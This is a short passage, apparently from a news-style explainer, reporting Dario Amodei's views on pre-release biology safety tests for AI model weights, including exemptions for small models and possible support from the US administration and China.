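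The tests would affect individuals mainly by limiting which new weights they can download. Amodei supported exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, so people could still publish and adapt most small models freely. A developer whose most capable model failed the biology tests might have to withhold the weights or find a way to make them safer. Amodei noted that the Trump administration had already moved towards testing before release, and thought even China might agree to such tests because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.
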